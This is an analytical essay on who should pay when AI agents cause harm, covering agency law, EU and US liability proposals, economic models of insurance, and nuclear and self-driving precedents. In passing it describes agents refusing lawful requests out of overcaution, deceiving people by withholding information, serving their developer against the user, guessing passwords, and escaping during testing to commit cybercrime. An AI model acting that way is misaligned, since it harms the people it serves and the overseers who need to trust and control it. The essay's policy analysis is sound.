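In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose the missing duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that companies design agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it.

A statute might require agents to take the care that a competent human would take in the same job. In the guesthouse case, the court would then ask whether a competent programmer would have let a program contact a website hundreds of times a second. If not, the agent has breached its duty, and the firm pays as an employer would for an employee. The owner still has to prove that the agent's work was substandard, so the firm isn't liable for every accident, but she no longer has to prove that a manager was careless.

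Critics can object that such duties are a fiction, because an agent owns nothing and can't go to prison. The duty then matters only for deciding when a company pays, and a legislature could impose that liability on the company directly. A Rhode Island bill from 2025 took this approach. Broadly, it would have made developers liable when a model harmed non-users through conduct that would have been a tort or crime had a human done it, provided no user had intended or could have anticipated that conduct. Ayres and Balkin (2024), whose work Kolt cites, similarly argue that courts can ascribe intentions to AI agents or judge their conduct by objective standards. Either approach fills the gap without treating the software as having legal duties.

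Choosing the standard of care is harder. A human programmer might be excused for missing a bug at the end of a long day, but an agent doesn't get tired and can test its code in seconds. However, it may lack the common sense to see that a tiny guesthouse's website can't handle as much traffic as a large booking site. If courts compared agents only with other agents, an industry that was careless as a whole would face a low standard.

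Many legal duties also depend on what someone knew or intended. Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately, and that agents can deceive people by withholding information. This problem affects fraud and most crimes, but a duty of reasonable care largely avoids it because a court can compare conduct with a standard.

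Companies might also blame the agent for breaking its own duties, the "responsibility laundering" that critics of legal personhood fear. A statute can prevent this by stating that an agent's breach never reduces the liability of the company behind it. Overcaution is harder to prevent. An agent that must obey the laws of every place its actions reach may refuse lawful requests because it can't resolve legal questions that lawyers dispute.

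### Why agency law's usual tools work less well

Even if courts treated software as a legal agent, the usual methods of controlling human agents might not work on it. Kolt illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what transactions are acceptable or how the agent may market its products. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. A human agent would also owe the user a duty of loyalty, which forbids using the user's confidential information for anyone else's benefit.

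An AI agent can violate that loyalty by serving the for-profit company that built it. For example, it might use what it learns about a customer for personalised marketing or to train new models, and the customer may not know that the conflict of interest exists. An agent could also pursue its own interests, though Kolt finds only limited, but growing, evidence that current agents do.

Kolt's warning covers three conventional remedies: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Incentives show the difference between human and AI agents most clearly. A commission motivates a salesperson who wants the money, but an AI agent isn't paid. The closest equivalent is the reward signal used in training, which the developer set long before the firm gave the agent any work. The firm therefore can't offer the agent a bonus for being careful with other people's websites.

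Speed and opacity make AI agents hard to monitor. A manager can review a clerk's bookings at the end of the day, but an agent may take thousands of actions in that time, and the manager may not be able to tell from a log why it took them. Enforcement relies on the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, neither of which gives software a reason to behave well. Shutting down one instance also leaves every other copy of the model running with the same flaw.

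Kolt's argument is strongest for a deployer or user, who has little beyond instructions and a contract. Unlike employers, developers can record every step an agent takes, run the same task a thousand times in a test environment and correct every copy at once. This suggests that legal pressure should fall on the companies that can do this, since the agent itself won't respond to it. Kolt would keep agency law but argues that it needs new technical and legal infrastructure.

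### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

Weil argued in 2024 that courts should apply this doctrine to the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems. The doctrine would not help the guesthouse owner, because her loss isn't physical, businesses commonly use agents, and a simple limit on requests would have prevented the crash. It better fits an agent that could disable a hospital's equipment or release chemicals from a plant despite every known precaution. Even then, a judge would have to be willing to treat software as the law treats dynamite.

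Legislators could impose strict liability without that analogy. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, favours it as a way to shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to make fortunes. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, suggested a narrower rule at a Senate hearing in September 2026. Under his proposal, developers and deployers would be strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious physical injury or death. For lesser harms, he suggested that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute.

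Animals may be a closer analogy than explosives. A dog can't commit a tort either, but courts can hold its keeper liable for the harm it does. A keeper who knows that a dog has unusually dangerous tendencies is strictly liable for the harm they cause, and the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable even without that knowledge. A firm that keeps using an agent after learning that it guesses passwords closely resembles the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. However, these rules mainly concern physical harm, and courts would have to extend them to software.

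### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law removes several of these obstacles. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

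The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and markets it or puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

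A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. These rules suit agents well because developers change their agents constantly.

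The directive also eases the problem of evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that type of damage; or
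- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use led to the damage.

The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. This could matter a great deal for AI agents because a victim would not have to explain why the neural network behaved as it did. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict that defence.

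The presumption about safety rules may have little effect on agents at first, because it depends on a developer breaking a duty, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The guesthouse owner would still get nothing under the directive. It compensates only natural persons, so a company can't claim. If she runs the guesthouse in her own name, she is a natural person, but the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. She can't claim for the thirty-room booking either, because the directive doesn't cover financial loss alone. If the program had wiped the family photographs on someone's personal website, that person could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it excludes most of the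 damage that a business agent is likely to do.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap by helping victims who sue under national negligence rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. It covered claims against deployers as well as developers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The guesthouse owner must therefore rely on whichever member state's ordinary law applies, which brings back most of the problems with negligence.

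### Four American drafts

Four US proposals would change who pays. None of them is law.

| Draft | Who is liable | Standard | Who can bring a case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers; deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system | Product liability: design, warnings, broken promises, unreasonably dangerous products | US and state attorneys general, individuals, classes of individuals | In the Senate since September 2025 |
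| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers of frontier models | Product liability, with a list of factors for judging defects | Injured people, under the state's existing law | Template of July 2026 for state legislatures |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Knowledge or recklessness for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | US and state attorneys general; civil liability as well | Announced at the end of September 2026 |
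| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Strict liability | Third parties who suffer harm | Discussion draft of October 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). The bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*), and it gained more cosponsors in 2026. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the bill treats violations of safety law as defects and lets courts infer a defect from some incidents. The guesthouse owner would still have to prove that the defect caused her loss.

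The bill concentrates liability on the developer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the court must dismiss the firm using the agent from the case if the developer is solvent and before the court, and the firm has neither substantially modified the agent nor misused it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the firm is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money from the developer. This protects victims when they can't collect from the developer, but it gives a firm little reason to be careful when its agent comes from a large American company. The firm that set up the Lisbon agent without testing it, for example, might pay nothing.

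The summary is less clear about whether businesses can sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but it lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue. An incorporated guesthouse might therefore have to rely on state law. The bill would displace only state provisions that conflict with it, and states could enact stronger protections. It would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, and require foreign developers to appoint a US representative who can accept legal papers.

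The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. The guesthouse owner could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party would then have to recover the others' shares. The bill would also void contracts that require a deployer to cover the developer's liability.

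The bill covers only frontier models, defined as those that work in at least two cognitive domains and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. Such a model would legally be a product, and its developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), prompts and ordinary configuration would not count as substantial alterations, so the developer of the Lisbon agent couldn't simply blame the firm's settings.

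Its test for defects deals directly with agents. A court would consider whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm. The appropriate controls depend on the model's autonomy. They range from approval of each action, to real-time monitoring, to limits set at the design stage for models that run by themselves in a bounded domain. A control that is impractical to use would not by itself protect the developer from liability, which should discourage "confirm" buttons that users click without looking. The list does not cover autonomous agents with open-ended tasks, where the question is hardest, although courts could consider other factors.

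Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. This is similar to the EU's approach to evidence, but the model bill isn't restricted to private individuals. However, the bill leaves the definition of compensable loss to each state's existing law, so the guesthouse owner might prove the defect and still lose her claim for the cancelled bookings.

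Hawley's other bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and impose both civil and criminal liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable, according to the same report, if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), which covered the bill before its release, described the developer's standard as "reckless design". The difference matters because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, whereas a developer could fall short of reasonable safeguards through carelessness.

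The existing hacking law already lets some victims sue, for instance when their losses reach $5,000 within a year, but it expressly bars civil claims for negligent software design. A reasonable-safeguards standard for developers would therefore be a major change if it applied to private lawsuits. The guesthouse owner would probably gain little from it, because the agent overloaded her site without breaking in. She would have a better case if the agent had guessed her password.

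Accounts conflict on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc explains that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The guesthouse owner would therefore not have to prove a lack of reasonable care, the hardest part of a negligence claim. Of the four drafts, Trahan's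 goes furthest towards holding developers responsible for an agent's conduct, and it is at the earliest stage. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

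## Economic models: what liability achieves and what compulsory insurance adds

Whether strict liability of the kind in the CLAIM Act would make agents safer depends partly on how much the developer could pay in damages. A company that could easily cover the damage from crashing a guesthouse's website may be unable to cover the damage if its agent wipes patient records at hundreds of hospitals. Economists have studied since the 1980s how this limit affects a company's behaviour before anything goes wrong.

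### The standard model of accidents

In the standard model, a company decides how much to spend each year on care, written x. For an AI developer, care might mean longer testing or more staff to monitor its agents. More care lowers the annual chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident would cause harm H, the yearly cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm:

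x + p(x)·H

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. The company should keep spending until another dollar of care reduces expected harm by only a dollar. This happens when −p′(x)·H = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar.

Under strict liability, the company owes its victims H. If its assets, A, are at least that large, it faces the same costs as society and chooses the best level of care. If they are smaller, it can lose only A, so it minimises a different sum:

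x + p(x)·min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. The company now stops spending when −p′(x)·A = 1, and because A is less than H, it stops too soon. This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, illustrated it with an electric utility that has $100 million in assets and is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on its safety.

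### A worked example

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm and the developer has assets of $1 billion. The developer could cut the annual chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1% by spending $30 million a year on care.

The precautions are well worth $30 million to society, because they cut expected harm from $100 million a year to $10 million, a saving of $90 million. But they cut the developer's own expected loss only from $10 million to $1 million. The developer would spend $30 million to save $9 million, so it doesn't take the precautions, even though the law makes it liable for all the harm.

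Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $5 billion of liability insurance. The insurer inspects its precautions and charges a premium equal to the expected payout, which is $50 million without the extra care and $5 million with it. The extra care therefore saves $45 million in premiums, more than its $30 million cost. Premium savings alone would cover that cost once the policy reaches about $3.3 billion, since 0.9% of that is $30 million. Because the harm exceeds the policy, the developer also still stands to lose its own assets, which lowers the break-even level of cover to about $2.4 billion.

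The result changes if the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones and charges everyone $50 million. Care then saves the developer nothing on the insured layer. The developer has $950 million left after paying the premium, so care is worth about $8.5 million to it, slightly less than with no insurance at all. The effect is worse for smaller accidents, because the insurer covers a $500 million accident that an uninsured developer would pay for itself. This weaker incentive to be careful is known as moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes more generally that compulsory cover tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to reduce care if they can't.

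Even a flat premium can discourage activities that aren't worth the risk. Without insurance, a careless developer expects to pay only $10 million a year for accidents, so it would launch an agent that earned $25 million, despite expected harm of $100 million. A $50 million premium would make that launch unprofitable.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the developer insured the full $10 billion, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell found that companies indifferent to risk would buy no insurance, and that risk-averse companies would buy it only if they had enough assets to protect.

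The government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep out the poorest companies, which may be the most careless, but it would also exclude some whose products are worth more than the harm they cause. For that reason, the best minimum in Shavell's model is always below the full harm. The best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care companies take. When they can't, the asset requirement may be better, since it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care.

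The choice of liability rule also matters, but only slightly in this example. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precautions pays nothing after an accident, so it would take them if it had at least $3 billion in assets, compared with about $3.3 billion under strict liability. This assumes that courts can reliably recognise careless AI development, which the guesthouse owner's difficulties make doubtful.

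### Simplifications

The example has one possible accident, with a known size and probability, and victims who always win their cases. It also assumes that insurers charge the expected payout, with nothing added for overheads, profit or uncertainty. In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money. If a company pays for care with money that victims could otherwise have claimed, the victims in effect bear part of the expense, so the company may take more care. This effect matters less when accidents are rare.

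The assumption that care changes only the probability of harm matters more for AI agents. An emergency stop may not prevent an accident but may make it less severe. If it reduced the harm from $10 billion to $7 billion, society would save $30 million a year in expectation. The developer would save nothing because it would be bankrupt either way, and an insurer with a $5 billion policy would have no reason to offer a discount. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies cases in which care affects the size of the harm and finds that the best policy could be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity.

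Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* makes a similar point about an AI system that kills a million people. Beyond a certain amount of harm, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing more. The essay proposes punitive damages, which exceed the amount needed to compensate the victim. A bankrupt company can't pay these either, so courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents that the company survives.

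Owners may also have more to lose than the company's current assets. If the developer in the example expected future profits worth another $9 billion and would lose them in bankruptcy, it would have the full $10 billion at stake and would take care. But a start-up running out of cash may worry more about surviving the year than about a rare accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which such a company can take even less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict.

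### When insurers can act as regulators

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect clients, refuse to cover some of them and require specific precautions. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven kinds of insurer activity that can amount to regulation, including underwriting, contract design and claims management. The general argument for relying on insurers is that they have better information and stronger incentives than the state. The Cato Institute's *How insurance substitutes regulation* argues that government regulators have no informational advantage on average and aren't paid for performance.

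Insurers sometimes succeed in reducing risk. American car insurers set up a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. In other cases, insurance made people less careful. Cristian Trout collects cases of both kinds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) to work out why they differ. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, though he says it did not fund the research.

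Trout first asks whether something is stopping companies from taking enough care, and then what insurers can do. Companies could, for example, be judgment-proof, risk losing ground to competitors if they spend on safety, expect the government to step in after a disaster, or share the human tendency to ignore very rare events. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can't improve on it and may make things worse. He therefore expects insurance to help little with accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and more with disasters that hurt strangers.

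The second step is to ask whether insurers would do anything about the problem. According to Trout, this depends on four factors:

- The policyholder: insurers put more work into a few large companies than into thousands of small ones, because each inspection costs money.
- The risk: insurers pay most attention to very large policies, above about $100 million by industry insiders' accounts. They struggle with crime, with harms that take decades to appear, and with law that keeps changing.
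- The insurer: specialists do better than generalists. Mutuals, insurance companies whose policyholders own them, do especially well because their owners benefit directly when losses fall.
- The insurance market: an insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit when it makes a client safer.

Pollution insurance fits this pattern fairly well. Studies find that insurance for small, frequent leaks has little benefit and sometimes increases pollution, while coverage for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm.

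Clear and strict liability also encourages insurers to prevent accidents, because that becomes the main way to reduce claims. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its client look careful in court. A dominant insurer may even prefer low safety standards across the industry, because courts often compare a company with its peers.

### Frontier AI and the case for deep cover

Trout tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay for an accident costing $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurance any company can buy. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising money, unless the accident scared off investors. Several smaller start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. His figures date from 2025, and he expected the start-ups' finances to change quickly.

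Trout was surprised to conclude that this was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold an extra $20 billion in cash. He is more concerned that developers are racing each other, that their founders tend to be overconfident, and that one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of them all. A LawAI post points out that safety research also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, a problem that liability alone cannot solve. The evidence for these claims is mostly indirect. For instance, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

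If he is right, the worked example describes small developers much better than large ones. A fair premium gives no new incentive to a company that can already pay for the accident, because it only replaces one expected cost with another. Trout accepts that premiums alone wouldn't fix a race between developers, so his proposal also relies on insurers for measures such as enforcing safety rules, funding research and refusing cover.

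He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | Broad, shallow requirement | Narrow, deep requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
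| Who may provide cover | Any insurer, including the company's own captive | Insurers with a high financial rating; no pure captives |

Trout prefers the narrow version. He expects that under the broad one, insurers would compete for business, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims before working out what to charge. Under his plan, a developer wouldn't have to insure the Lisbon agent against crashing websites, but it would need cover for an agent that escaped during testing and committed major cybercrimes. His plan conflicts with proposals to require cover for every sufficiently autonomous agent, whoever deploys it.

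A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Large companies often use captives to meet insurance requirements cheaply. If an AI developer did this, it would pay premiums to itself and employ the people judging its risk, and no outsider could refuse it cover.

Insurers may not want to sell the policies. They told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at about 6–10% of the policy limit per year, but he expects the market to fail well below $2 billion of cover. At those rates, the $5 billion policy in the worked example would cost $300–500 million a year instead of $50 million. The developer has only $1 billion, so it couldn't pay that for long. Trout believes the major developers could afford high premiums and suggests that smaller ones could carry less cover.

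To create a supply of insurance, he would encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, he would threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares the risk. Operators of American nuclear plants use both a mutual and a specialised insurer. A mutual would let developers police one another and share the cost of safety research. But it would be owned by the companies whose overconfidence and haste it is supposed to correct. It would also be small. If five members each paid $200 million a year, one $2 billion claim would use up two years of everyone's premiums. The high financial rating is meant to guard against underpricing, but it can't guarantee that members will be strict with one another.

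### Objections and replies

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose work Trout draws on, doubt that insurers prevent much harm. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. A deductible, for example, leaves the client to pay the first part of any loss, so that part is simply uninsured. Insurers also have little reason to invest in prevention, because once a client is safer, a competitor can offer it a lower premium.

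Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour considerably, and that a single specialised insurer wouldn't have to worry about competitors. The objection is also weaker for a judgment-proof company because, as in the worked example, a premium that reflects care can give it an incentive it didn't have before. The objection is therefore strongest for the largest developers, where Trout's case depends on insurers doing more than setting prices.

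Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some employment insurers have focused on coaching employers to avoid lawsuits, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information confidential. A LawAI post, whose author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, acknowledges that AI insurers could do the same.

Pricing is a harder problem. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. Catastrophes are too rare for past claims to help much. If an insurer covered five careless developers for 20 years, each with a 1% annual chance of disaster, there would still be a 37% chance of no disaster in the whole period. The insurer could hardly tell from its claims whether each developer's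 annual risk was 1% or 0.1%. It would have to examine their precautions and know which ones work.

In response, Trout says insurers can set crude prices based on a company's size and where customers use its products. Like the flat premium in the example, these prices would discourage reckless expansion even if they didn't reward care. Insurers can also require specific precautions as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with a second login step. He adds that a government agency would find AI risks just as hard to assess.

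Trout also argues that insurers handle a danger reasonably well once they know it exists. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, whereas business-interruption insurers had not and lost heavily. But Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers also stayed profitable because they capped or excluded the worst catastrophes. His proposal would prohibit some of those exclusions, so their record is weak evidence that insurers could price the cover he wants.

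Losses from AI could also occur together. Insurance works best when clients' accidents are largely independent, but most agents rely on three families of models, so a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of deployers on the same day. Insuring a few developers makes this risk easier to see and cap, but doesn't remove it.

Cost and politics raise further objections. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. Strict liability would make businesses insure the same injuries again and raise prices to cover the cost, which could outweigh the gain in safety. This matters less for catastrophes, which existing policies commonly exclude or cap. Insurers might also lobby to limit their clients' liability, although Trout cites a study that found little sign that insurers had influenced earlier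 American reforms. Governments could come to rely on insurers and neglect their own expertise, a danger Trout takes seriously but leaves largely unresolved.

Some harms never lead to legal claims. Trout gives the example of local newsrooms that closed because of changes in advertising and social media algorithms, where nobody could say which company owed what to whom. Agents could cause similar losses, spread thinly over millions of people. Compulsory insurance would not cover these losses, because it pays only when the insured party is liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans for frontier AI, also stresses that insurance depends on liability.

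## Historical precedents and current bills: licensing with insurance

Insurers can refuse to cover a reckless developer, but this stops the developer from operating only if the law requires insurance. A licensing authority can stop the developer directly, but it loses no money if it misjudges the danger. The rules for American nuclear power and British self-driving cars combine licensing with insurance. Several proposals would license AI companies or agents, but few of them include insurance.

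### How a licence tied to insurance works

Suppose the law required a licence for any agent that can install software on live servers. The firm with the Lisbon agent would go through four stages:

1. Entry: the firm tells the authority what the agent can access and shows that it meets the conditions, such as passing certain tests and having a stop control that works.
2. Proof of cover: an insurer confirms that the firm has a policy of at least the required size. The insurer makes its own assessment first, and may refuse or ask for changes.
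3. Inspection: the authority checks that the firm is keeping to its licence, while the insurer looks for anything likely to lead to a claim.
4. Suspension: if the firm breaks the conditions or its policy lapses, it has to switch the agent off. The insurer must warn the authority before cancelling a policy, so the firm can't quietly carry on without one.

The required cover addresses the judgment-proof problem in the accident model, and the licence gives an insurer's refusal to cover an agent some force. But the agent may never be properly examined if the insurer treats the licence as proof of safety while the authority assumes that no insurer would cover an agent it hadn't examined.

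### US nuclear power

A company that wants to run a commercial reactor in the United States must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about both its construction and its operation (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also requires the operator to have financial protection. Congress passed the Act partly to encourage private investment by capping what an operator could owe after an accident.

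Reactor owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private insurance per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all the country's large power reactors cover the excess, with an equal share for each reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident, and they are capped at about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

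The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, including 94 in operation and one at San Onofre that still participates. The second layer is worth 95 × $158 million, or about $15 billion. If that isn't enough, operators can owe a further 5%, or $7.9 million, per reactor. With this surcharge and the first layer, the total is about $16.3 billion. An operator never owes more than about $25 million per reactor in a single year for one accident, so the second layer could take more than six years to fill.

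The industry owes nothing beyond that total, and Congress has committed to consider whether to provide further relief. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has already reached several times the American total.

In return for the cap, victims get a simpler claim. The insurance covers suppliers and contractors as well as the operator, so victims don't have to work out whether a faulty pump or a careless engineer caused the accident. If the accident is serious enough, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) calls this strict, exclusive and limited liability, and recommends the same for developers of the most advanced AI models.

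The shared layer gives a reactor's owner only a weak reason to take care, but a much stronger reason to monitor other operators. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the site's policy would pay $0.5 billion and owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The charge for the reactor that caused the accident would be the same as for any other, only 1% of the damage, although its owner would probably also lose a very expensive power station.

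American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on nuclear liability cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited competes with it for some other types of cover. The mutual's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout reports that the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking warnings the utility had not acted on to its board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

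This is good evidence that an industry can regulate itself when its members share the cost of accidents and a regulator can shut them down. It is weaker evidence that the insurance would work after a catastrophe, because no accident has ever triggered the retrospective premiums. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer of coverage.

The early years may be more relevant to AI. In 1957, private insurers had almost no accidents to learn from and would provide only $60 million of cover. The federal government promised up to $500 million more, and shared premiums replaced most of that promise only after the industry had grown. Congress later required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change the scheme, including how much private insurance was available.

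### British self-driving cars

Britain regulated self-driving cars in two stages. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 determines who pays after a crash, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 determines which cars may drive themselves and who is responsible for how they drive.

Under the 2024 Act, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires official safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for it, called the authorised self-driving entity, which is usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to keep the vehicle safe. The government can demand information from the company, order it to fix problems, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.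 Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false safety information, can be a crime.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. The user must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy, and take over after the car gives reasonable warning that they need to. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee it.

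Suppose a self-driving car knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist claims against the car's insurer and has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer pays, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software company. To do so, the insurer may have to prove that the software was defective, but it has lawyers and a file of similar claims, which an injured cyclist does not. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries.

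There is little experience of these rules so far. The insurance provisions took effect in 2021, but for the first few years they had no recognised self-driving cars to apply to. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the full authorisation system working in the second half of 2027.

### What carries over to AI agents

| | Nuclear power | Self-driving cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority counts | 95 reactors | Vehicles with number plates | Copies that can start, split and stop within seconds |
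| Standard of safety | Detailed engineering rules | A careful and competent driver | None for general-purpose agents |
| Loss record | Few accidents, decades of inspections | Long for human drivers, short for software | Short, and soon out of date |
| Typical harm | Injury and contamination | Injury and damaged property | Varies with permissions; often purely financial |
| Who pays first | The site's insurer, then every operator | The car's insurer | Whoever a court finds liable |

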